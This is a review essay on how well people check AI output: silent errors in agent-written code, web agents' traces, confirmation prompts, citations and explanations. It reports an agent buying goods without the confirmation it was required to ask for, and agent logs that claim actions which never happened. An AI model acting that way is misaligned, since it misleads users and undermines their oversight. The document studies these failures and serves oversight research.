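Dissanayake and colleagues began *Looks Fine to Me* by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its output without much checking. The interviewees checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake or when the system had been right before. Some knew they weren't checking, while others realized it only after something went wrong. One of the latter said that finding that an AI had cited an article that did not exist "snapped me out of it".

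The researchers tested whether people check without such a jolt, and whether a jolt has a lasting effect. Each of the 36 participants completed six programming tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one with a silent error and one that visibly failed the automatic checks. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned that the automatic checks covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee correct code.

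Participants fixed the silent error in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). Between rounds, they saw how their first three solutions performed in fuller tests. One participant, who had expected to pass all three but failed one, began to suspect "a trap in the questions".

About the same share of participants made an extra check in both rounds, but their checks were more effective in the second. The number who produced evidence of the error rose from 15 to 20, and the number who recognized it rose from 11 to 19. They may have become more suspicious, or they may have had more practice. Either way, the first round is probably a better guide to ordinary work, because programmers don't normally have their last three tasks marked before they start the next one.

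### Where the checks broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in all 71 tasks with a silent error:

| How the check ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the compulsory automatic check | 6 |
| The participant made only a generic check | 23 |
| The participant tested for a different problem | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the error but misread it | 5 |
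| The participant recognized the error but did not fix it | 4 |
| The participant fixed the error | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, participants never tested anything specific to the task. They recognized the error in 30 of the 35 cases where they saw evidence of it. The main difficulty was therefore thinking of the right test.

One of the tasks, called Billing, shows why. The agent had to write a function that added up what each member of a club owed. Approved charges should count toward the total, refunds should reduce it and cancelled charges should have no effect. The agent's code ignored refunds as if they were cancellations. With some invented amounts, three possible tests would give these results:

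| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| A $40 charge | $40 | $40 |
| A $40 charge and a cancelled $25 charge | $40 | $40 |
| A $40 charge and a $40 refund | $0 | $40 |

Only a test with a refund can reveal the error. A participant who ran the first two tests would have good reason to feel careful, since the second covers a rule specific to the task, but repeating those tests with different amounts would not expose the error. Asking the agent to check its own code would not necessarily help either, and some participants relied on the agent to think of the difficult cases.

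In the easiest task, Billing, nine of 12 participants fixed the error. In the hardest, Conflicts, only one did. The Conflicts code was supposed to merge overlapping classes in the same room, but it also merged classes that ran back to back. A class from nine to ten and another from ten to eleven became one class from nine to eleven. To catch this, a participant had to think of testing a class that started the minute another ended.

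Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time went to repairing the error and testing the repair, so the difference does not show that five more minutes would have helped those who missed it. Time alone was also not enough to fix the error in Conflicts, where participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes, compared with 6.1 in Billing.

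### Confidence in work that contains errors

Participants were almost as confident when they had missed a silent error as when they had fixed it. On a five-point scale, their confidence in the first round averaged 4.30 when they had fixed the error and 4.12 when they had missed it. In the second round, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. An "Are you sure?" button would therefore have stopped few of the errors they missed.

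Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. These ratings averaged 4.14 when participants caught the error and 3.49 when they missed it. Sixteen participants caught one silent error and missed the other, and they rated themselves almost a full point more thorough on the one they caught. The ratings are useful only for comparing a person's own checks with each other, because people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than others. Finding an error may also have made participants feel they had been thorough, which would make the rating less useful as a warning.

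Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy among 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code stating something that must be true, for example that a function's result is in alphabetical order. Some researchers hope that people will review short assertions instead of reading all the code an AI writes. Each programmer judged ten assertions written by a language model. About half were incorrect, and the researchers had selected these from errors the model made itself.

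The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and rejected 49% of the incorrect ones, with confidence of about four out of five for both. Because they also rejected 26% of the correct assertions, some of their success with the incorrect ones came from a general tendency to reject assertions.

These false alarms would be costly in practice, where errors are rarer. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 assertions are incorrect. A programmer with the same accuracy would reject about 25 of the incorrect ones, along with

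950 × 26% = 247

correct ones. About ten of every 11 rejections would be mistaken, and 25 incorrect assertions would still get through. A programmer who kept finding that the AI had been right after all might well start rejecting less.

In ten further sessions, programmers thought aloud as they judged assertions. They often compared each part of an assertion with the function's written description. This can fail when each part resembles the description but the assertion as a whole is wrong. One incorrect assertion mentioned sorting, shared items and duplicates, as the description did, but it would have rejected a correct answer if an item appeared twice in the first list.

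### What happens after a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues found some evidence that people check work more carefully after a visible failure, but only on the very next task. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came immediately after a task that had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between.

Participants fixed 39% of the silent errors that came before the visible failure in a round, but only one in 11 (9%) when a correct task came between the failure and the error. If the failure had put people on guard and a single success had merely undone that effect, they should have returned to their usual rate. The one in 11 is therefore more surprising than the 12 in 24.

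Those 11 tasks came from only six people. If they had the same 39% chance of fixing each error as everyone else, they would fix one or none of 11 about 3.5% of the time:

0.61¹¹ + 11 × 0.39 × 0.61¹⁰ ≈ 0.035

The true probability is likely higher, because most of these people contributed two tasks and someone who misses one error is more likely to miss the other. The published figures also differ by one fixed error. Overall, people fixed 14 of 35 silent errors after a visible failure (40%), but the counts for the two groups add up to 13. If the missing one belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to two in 11.

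The 39% is also an imperfect baseline, because participants met the three kinds of task in the same order in both rounds. Anyone who had the silent error first in the second round had already seen a visible failure in the first round. The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty, but they regard it as suggestive and call for larger studies.

People who see an AI fail may also respond by using it less. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI tool for making diagrams and set its error rate to 10%, 30% or 50%. Participants who saw more errors used the tool less. Errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones, even though failing at a simple task might make an AI seem less trustworthy.

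Using a tool less protects people from its errors, but it isn't the same as checking its work more closely. It also depends on errors being visible. If an agent makes only silent errors, its work always appears to succeed, so the user has no reason to use it less or check it more closely.

### Skill, experience and instruction

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so their percentages represent about two of 12 errors and eight of 14. Participants who often delegated multi-step tasks to AI agents showed no detectable difference in thoroughness or success from those who rarely did.

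This makes sense if the hard part is thinking of the right test. A programmer who has written billing software knows that refunds cause trouble, and using agents a lot does not teach this. Needing that experience is also a problem for delegation, because agents let people produce code they could not have written. Less experienced participants caught fewer errors, but their confidence was not correspondingly lower.

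Skill only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Both groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct, so their accuracy on those cases would not have shown who could catch the mistakes.

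In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested whether teaching people how an AI system works helps them check its output better. They had 48 people write a cover letter with an AI writing assistant. Everyone watched a video on how to use the assistant, and half saw a longer version that also explained how it produced its suggestions. The researchers planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

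These mistakes were easy to recognize and fix, and most participants noticed that the suggestions contained errors. Yet those who had learned how the assistant worked accepted more faulty suggestions per word and wrote letters with more language errors. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system may have led these participants to trust it too much.

The evidence that instruction did harm is fairly weak. The analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory, and 16 of the 24 people who saw the basic video were native English speakers, compared with ten of the 24 who saw the longer one, although native language had no significant effect. An earlier pilot with eight people had the opposite result. In the pilot, 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who knew how the system worked contained errors, compared with 22% for the others. Still, the main experiment gave no sign that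 the longer video helped.

Another approach makes people stop and think before they approve something. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plan and the resulting draft for each of five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained an error: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps. Participants could earn a bonus for good feedback, but they were generally less accurate on the tasks with errors.

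Before giving their final judgement, one group of participants had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second group had to say what would happen if a key step failed or changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. People who only identified assumptions gave the most accurate feedback, and those who only considered a failed or changed step gave the least accurate, but neither group differed significantly from the people who answered no questions.

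When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the ranking reversed, and the assumptions group became the least accurate. In the adjusted results, people also did better on the tasks with errors, again the reverse of the raw figures. Both reversals would make sense if the statistical model had predicted wrong answers instead of right ones, but the paper presents it as a model of accuracy. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is poor evidence that such questions help people find errors in plans.

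### Comparing drafting with delegation

The doctors in the patient-message experiment caught about a third of the errors in AI drafts, and the programmers fixed 39% of the silent errors in an agent's code. These similar rates are weak evidence that people check drafts and delegated work about equally well, because the experiments used different people, tasks and errors. A different choice of errors could have put either group ahead.

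The programmers' work was also much like drafting. The agent wrote one short function, shown in an editor next to the requirements, and the code had no effect until the participant submitted it. But someone who delegates a longer task may come back to find that the agent has changed 20 files, or has already made a booking and sent a message.

*Code with Me or for Me* (2025) directly compares the two arrangements, looking at how developers work with a copilot, which offers code as they write, and with an agent. Its conclusions are mainly about productivity and the experience of using the tools. It calls for agents to be more transparent and to involve people more effectively, but it doesn't establish whether developers would catch more errors with a copilot or an agent.

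Reports of real incidents suggest that delegation adds a kind of error that the experiments described here leave out. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examines 152 incidents in which people failed to catch or recover from an AI system's error. In 114 of them, mostly where the system had little autonomy, the error was in a finished output that looked correct. In the other 38, an agent carried an error into later steps. If Lena's agent picks the wrong Thursday, for instance, it will book the wrong day and give Sam the same wrong date, so comparing the booking with the message will not reveal the mistake.

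These counts can't show which kind of error is more common, because people report only the incidents they discover. But silent errors in agents' code do occur outside the laboratory. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) analyses 170 confirmed cases in which agents' work failed to meet a task's security requirements without any outward sign.

To compare drafting and delegation fairly, researchers would need to plant the same error in both. They could randomly assign some people to approve each part of a task as the AI drafts it and others to review everything at the end. They would also need to record whether people noticed the error in time to stop it.

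## Studies of agents that shop, order and book

A programmer can test an agent's code before using it, but someone who has an agent shop or book on the web often has only a confirmation page and the agent's report to check. Both can look right even when the order or booking is wrong.

An agent's account of its actions may not match what happened on the page. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise commercial agents. On a travel task, the agent's list of actions recorded a click on July 4, but the screenshot showed July 9, so anyone who read only the list would have approved the wrong day.

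Unstated assumptions are harder to catch because the agent's report can match the page even when the assumption is wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to use an agent to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State and so could not get the resident price. Only two of the 12 participants noticed, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

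Users may also never learn about an option that the agent passed over, and an order that goes through without error can still be a poor choice. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, quote a participant who had watched an agent choose a product: "I did not even see other ones."

### What people catch in an agent's trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that shows users a trace. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, people ran three errands at once and could edit the agent's plan or take over its browser. They and the agent together failed this often:

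| Errand | Failed attempts |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to an online cart | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Compare annual passes with daily tickets at an aquarium | 10 of 12 |

These are not detection rates, because they also depend on how often the agent made a mistake.

In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed all three items as added, but the cart held only two. The participant read the log and believed it. Checking the cart would have revealed the mistake.

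The recipe searches were harder to check. Most failures happened because the agent did not scroll down to the site's appetizer section. Every recipe on its list could be correct, so a person would have had to search the site to find out what was missing.

Noticing an error didn't always lead participants to the correct answer. In six of the ticket comparisons, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

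The second study tested three shorter ways to present the trace. A flowchart showed the main steps in order. A written summary linked its statements to screenshots. A checklist set out what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged whether the answers to finished tasks were correct:

| Presentation | Wrong answers judged correctly | Correct answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
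|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 7.1 minutes |
| Written summary | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 4.9 minutes |
| Checklist | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 9.0 minutes |

Each presentation had different tasks, so the checklist may have done best because the errors in its tasks were easier to find. People also spent the most time on it. The flowchart may have done badly because it can show that the agent visited a sensible page without showing that the agent misread it. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable.

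For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full trace and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, and the published averages imply that none of this gain came from catching more errors:

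| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average confidence when people accepted a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

With the original display, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less confident than people who accepted a correct one. With the new display, the two groups were about equally confident, so low confidence was no longer a sign that someone had accepted a wrong answer.

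The green check marks may be partly responsible. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account of which requirements it had met, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a check mark.

Participants missed only 11 errors with each display, so the size of the rise in confidence is very uncertain, and the time saving could be due to chance. Participants could use the browser freely, and many checked the answer by doing the task themselves. Several wanted a quicker way to check because they would not make that effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake.

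### Whether it helps to involve users in the plan

A user who reviews an agent's plan could catch a problem before the agent acts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and a simulated assistant running on GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. The six tasks included a flight booking, a credit card payment and a repair appointment. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action as the assistant carried it out, some could do both and some neither.

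Each participant said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers counted the answer as right if the participant trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one. All four groups were right about half the time, whether or not they could edit the plan. Being able to correct the actions did not help people judge the outcome either.

Of the 121 people who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one. Their edits slightly lowered the average quality of the plans, mainly by spoiling good ones. When the assistant started with a flawless plan for setting some alarms, it succeeded 95% of the time if nobody could intervene and 75% if people could edit only the plan. Editing did help with a currency exchange whose plan combined two transactions in one step. The assistant never completed both transactions without an edit, but did so in 10% to 13% of cases when people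 could edit. Frequent changes to plans, like the frequent rejections in Claude Code, don't show that people find the flaws.

One of the tasks comes close to directly measuring how people review a booked appointment. The user wanted a television repaired at six the next evening and asked for the reservation number. When the assistant worked alone, it submitted the repair request twice. Only 3% to 10% of participants, depending on the group, judged the plan correctly, while 41% to 60% judged the outcome correctly.

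The low figure for the plan may not reflect carelessness, because the plan's last step, sending the user the reservation number, was what the user had asked for. The step was a flaw only because the assistant had no tool for it and might repeat an earlier action instead. A double booking is easier to recognize once it has happened, yet about half of the participants still misjudged the result. Participants didn't need real repairs, so we can't tell from the experiment how often people check real appointments or how many wrong ones they catch beforehand.

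Letting people correct the assistant's actions helped most with a trip to Japan, where the plan was sound but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Still, only 22% or 23% of people who could correct its actions ended up with the right trip, compared with 3% to 6% of those who could not.

### What supervisors notice on manipulative pages

Some websites try to steer visitors, for example by ticking a consent box in advance or adding an extra item to the cart. Tang and colleagues built 16 mock websites, each with a different manipulative design. They asked 22 people to complete eight tasks alone and to supervise Operator, an early web agent from OpenAI, on the other eight. Participants watched recordings of Operator's work and could approve what it did by letting the recording continue or object by skipping the task.

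The published rates show that people avoided ten of the manipulative designs more often when supervising an agent than when working alone, four equally often and two less often, although the paper's text counts 14 improvements. But participants reported no awareness of a manipulative design 66% of the time when supervising, compared with 59% when working alone.

People could avoid a trap without noticing it because they often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. Operator's own behaviour probably mattered too. In a separate test without supervisors, it avoided 11 of the designs by itself and stopped to ask the user in the other five. If the recordings followed the same course, the supervisors' judgement mattered mainly for those five:

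| Manipulative design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful option selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| A confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose personal information | 25% | 50% |
| Important information in disguise | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Only about 10 to 12 people dealt with each design in each arrangement, so the fall in the last row could easily be due to chance. The gains for preselected options and confusing questions are larger, and suggest that a pause can help when it draws attention to a specific choice. But people still fell for the disguised information two-thirds of the time, perhaps because a pause doesn't show them where to look.

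Supervisors tended to look where the agent looked. Four admitted considering only the item it selected, and two inspected only the browser tab it had opened. Thirteen had to guess why it had made its choices. One participant at first accepted the agent's choice of trash bags, but decided against them after returning to the website and suspecting they were too small. Supervisors have little chance of making that comparison if they see only the agent's path.

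### When a check saves time

Users could avoid redoing a whole errand if the agent stopped for a check partway through, but too many stops would take longer than fixing the mistakes. Zhou and colleagues modelled this trade-off after observing how people dealt with agents' errors. People usually looked at the final result first. If it was wrong, they went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake, then told the agent how to correct it. The agent then redid that step and everything after it.

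Suppose the agent has taken n steps since the last check. Let C be the time a check takes, D the time needed to inspect one past step and R the time the agent needs to redo one. If P(m) is the chance that the first mistake occurs at step m, then

expected time = C + the sum over every m of P(m) × [m × D + (n − m + 1) × R]

The formula leaves out the time spent explaining the correction, since the user has to explain it no matter when the check happens.

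For example, suppose an agent fills a shopping cart in four steps and gets each one right 90% of the time. A check takes five seconds, inspecting a step takes another five, and redoing a step takes 20. To keep the calculation short, assume that the agent always succeeds on its second attempt. If its first mistake is at step 1, the user inspects one step and the agent redoes all four, which takes 5 + 80 = 85 seconds. With a single check at the end, the expected time is

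5 + 0.1 × 85 + 0.09 × 70 + 0.081 × 55 + 0.0729 × 40 ≈ 27.2 seconds

The same calculation for other schedules, and for a more reliable agent, gives:

| When the user checks | Each step 90% reliable | Each step 98% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 27.2 seconds | 9.9 seconds |
| After step 2 and at the end | 24.4 seconds | 13.0 seconds |
| After every step | 30.0 seconds | 22.0 seconds |

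One extra check is worth the time with the less reliable agent, because it can stop an early mistake from spoiling later steps. With the more reliable agent, checking only at the end is quicker.

In the full model, the agent can fail again on a second attempt, and each step can have its own reliability and cost. The model works backward from the end of the task to find the schedule of checks with the lowest expected time. In the paper's five-step example, the steps are between 70% and 90% reliable. Once the user has verified step 1, the best schedule has checks after steps 2, 3 and 5.

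Zhou and colleagues then tested their schedules on 48 people from a university community. Participants supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Intermediate checks cut the average task time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5%) compared with a single check at the end. Shopping tasks were 17% faster. Each check also took 38% less time, since people only had to consider the most recent steps. Thirty-nine participants preferred the intermediate checks.

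Intermediate checks shortened the task by about 29% when the agent's error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% longer when the error came late.

The experiment probably overstates the average saving, because the agent made an error in every pair of trials that the researchers compared. In their shopping task, the agent has eight steps and is 87.5% reliable on each. It would complete

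0.875⁸ ≈ 34%

of orders without a mistake, and in those orders extra checks could only add time. The experiment also did not test simpler schedules on people, so a single check halfway through might have worked as well as the calculated ones.

More importantly, the model assumes that users can tell whether a result is correct. They may be able to when an item is missing from a cart, but participants in the third Magentic-UI study caught only 13 of 24 wrong answers. In Zhou and colleagues' own preliminary study, people failed to identify the error in five of 40 runs. Two of these were hotel bookings in which it was unclear what counted as an error. For example, the agent chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, which some travellers would have wanted.

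The model also measures only time, so it leaves out the harm from irreversible mistakes. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems might require a check before every high-stakes action, no matter how reliable the agent is.

### When consumer agents ask for approval

Companies that sell personal agents already promise checks of this kind. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. Users decide which services Muse can reach and can, for instance, let it read their email but not send any. They can also open a record of everything it has done and plans to do.

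A separate system called Sentinel decides whether to allow each of Muse's actions, block it or refer it to the user. SiliconANGLE reports that Sentinel asks the user only when it finds no existing policy that authorizes the action, so a policy works as a standing permission. In Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), executives acknowledge the risk of approval fatigue. Muse therefore lets lower-risk tasks go ahead if the user has already authorized them. Users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period.

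Meta's examples don't make clear whether Muse would ask before moving Lena's dentist appointment. Booking a flight involves a payment, but Lena can change an appointment on the clinic's website without paying or sending an email. If Muse treated the change as a low-risk task that she had already authorized, she might see the new date only afterwards, in the record of completed actions.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* sets a more specific rule, requiring explicit confirmation for certain actions, including financial transactions, sending emails and deleting calendar events. OpenAI chose these actions based on how much harm a mistake could do and how easily the user could reverse it. It is unclear whether Dots, OpenAI's newer personal agents, follow the same rule. Users of OpenAI's agents for teams decide when an agent needs approval, for example before it sends an email. The help page *ChatGPT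 agent* describes another OpenAI agent, since withdrawn, that would pause for confirmation "when needed".

Even a clear rule protects users only if the agent follows it. In early 2025, Operator bought eggs for a journalist without asking for the required confirmation, according to the journalist's account in the NZ Herald. OpenAI told the journalist that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards and that the company was working on stricter confirmation requirements.

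When an agent does ask for confirmation, the user still has to recognize the mistake. Sherwood News reports that during OpenAI's testing, Operator made consequential errors in 13 of 100 sample tasks, such as emailing the wrong person, ordering the wrong food or setting a medication reminder for the wrong date. OpenAI reported that its safeguards, which include confirmation prompts, reduced the error rate by about 90%. But a prompt prevents a wrong reminder only if the user knows the right date and compares it with the one on the screen.

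## Experiments on fluent wording, polished output and explanations

When checking takes effort, people may judge an AI system's output by how it is presented. They may call output "fluent" because it reads smoothly, sounds confident, is long and detailed, or looks finished, like a formatted document or a working app. Output can have some of these qualities without the others. An agent can sound confident in a short message, such as "You're definitely booked for Thursday", or explain in long, smooth prose why it isn't sure.

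Many experiments ask people how much they trust an answer or record whether they accept it, but neither measure shows whether they checked it. Only some experiments record checks, such as opening a source.

### Smooth prose, confident tone and length

Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style as a sign of accuracy. To show that fluent wording itself has this effect, an experiment would have to give some people smooth sentences and others clumsy ones, while keeping the facts, length and expressed certainty the same. The experiments described here varied other features.

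Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 179 people to estimate the chance that an AI's answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions were correct. They separately varied the confidence each answer expressed (high, medium or low) and the explanation that came with it (long, short or none). An answer might begin "I am sure" or "I am not sure", for example. Depending on the model, the typical long explanation had 64 to 115 words and the typical short one 24 to 34.

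People gave higher estimates of the chance that an answer was correct when its wording was more confident. Their estimates were also higher with long explanations than with short ones, and higher with short ones than with none. But the longer explanations did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. For a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, a person's estimates would rank the correct one higher about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, compared with 50% for guessing.

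In a related experiment with ordinary explanations, people scored about 59% to 60% on the same measure, while the models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%. The probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations did not convey. These results concern people's confidence in the answers, not how often they would have checked them.

### Adopting a chatbot's wrong answers

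Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In three experiments, they gave 1,372 people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

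Participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short justification. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when it was set to give the correct answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. They consulted it on about half of the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they adopted it 79.8% of the time. People with access were also more confident in their answers than people without it (77% versus 65%).

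The 79.8% doesn't show how often people failed to think. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one that people tend to reach themselves, so some participants may have worked on the puzzle and made the same mistake. The fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. If the chatbot affected only the 52.8% of these puzzles on which people consulted it, it lowered their accuracy there by about

(45.8 − 31.5) ÷ 0.528 ≈ 27 percentage points

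Shaw and Nave suggest that people treat the chatbot's fluent, confident answers as authoritative. But they didn't vary the wording, so a hesitant chatbot might have had the same effect.

In another experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among participants who received neither the rewards nor the feedback. They also rejected fewer of its correct answers (7.8% compared with 12.4%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

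The experiment doesn't separate the effect of money from that of feedback. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this suppression even when the advice is wrong and people are paid for accuracy, which suggests that money alone may not be enough. Feedback may matter more, since the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* also caught more silent errors after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed.

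### Documents and apps that look finished

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) compares what users did when its Claude chatbot produced a document, app, piece of code or similar item with what they did in other conversations. It covers 9,830 conversations of several turns each from one week in January 2026, and 1,209 of them produced such an item. In those conversations, users gave more instructions but questioned the result less:

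| What users did in the conversation | Difference when Claude produced an item |
|---|---|
| Clarified their goal | +14.7 percentage points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 points |
| Asked Claude to explain its reasoning | −3.1 points |
| Checked facts | −3.7 points |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 points |

One explanation is that people ask fewer questions about work that looks finished. But the finding is a correlation, and the type of task could also explain it. People choose what to ask for, and someone designing a birthday card has fewer facts to check than someone asking about a medicine, however polished the result looks.

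The data also miss any checks that users made outside the conversation. Users can click the buttons in an app, compare a holiday schedule with a calendar, or show the schedule to a colleague. If they find nothing wrong, they may never mention the check to Claude. People probably have more ways to test a working app than a paragraph of advice, so they could check apps more while questioning Claude less.

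Shorter conversations are unlikely to explain the difference. Users who refined Claude's work over several exchanges were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning as those who didn't. Such refinement was more common when Claude produced an item, which should have led to more questions. To find out whether a finished look causes people to check less, researchers could show some people plain text and others the same content as a polished document, and record every check they make.

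### Citations that nobody opens

Citations can help people check an answer, but they can also make it look already checked. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI-written search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 Americans. Adding references increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and invalid references increased both as much as valid ones.

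In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions. Some answers had one or five citations, which were either relevant or taken at random from other people's questions. People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Random citations were less convincing than relevant ones, perhaps because a web address about an unrelated subject is easier to spot than an invalid link that looks plausible.

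Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (just under 10%). A check may have been no more than hovering over a citation to see its address. Participants had less trust in the answers they checked, but the experiment doesn't show whether checking lowered their trust or doubt led them to check. Li and Aral found that people with more trust in AI answers clicked more, so a click can also be a sign of interest.

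People may overlook citations even when their task is to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students evaluated answers from nine chat systems. They engaged most with ChatGPT's references, hovering over about 22% of them and clicking about 12%. They could have judged some answers from their own knowledge instead.

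Citations helped in an experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, where the sources were real and relevant. They gave 308 people hard factual questions along with an AI's answers, half of them wrong:

| What came with the AI's answer | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
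| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without any additions, people agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

People opened a source in about a quarter of the cases where they had the option, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When the AI was wrong, those who opened a source answered correctly more often than those who didn't (37% vs. 24%), but opening one often wasn't enough to correct the AI's mistake. In a separate study, people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT clicked on sources at a much higher rate, 63.8%. Being watched may have made them more careful, so observed sessions may overstate how much people check.

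### Explanations

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding an explanation made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Some explanations contradicted the answer. In one, the AI answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People still agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contained contradictions, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations.

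Explanations can also make people more confident without making them much more accurate. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. After they saw the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of five, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The programmers who judged AI-written code were similarly confident whether they were right or wrong.

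Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of explanation. They asked high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, with about 25 people seeing each kind. Participants received 25 cents for each correct judgement:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
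|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

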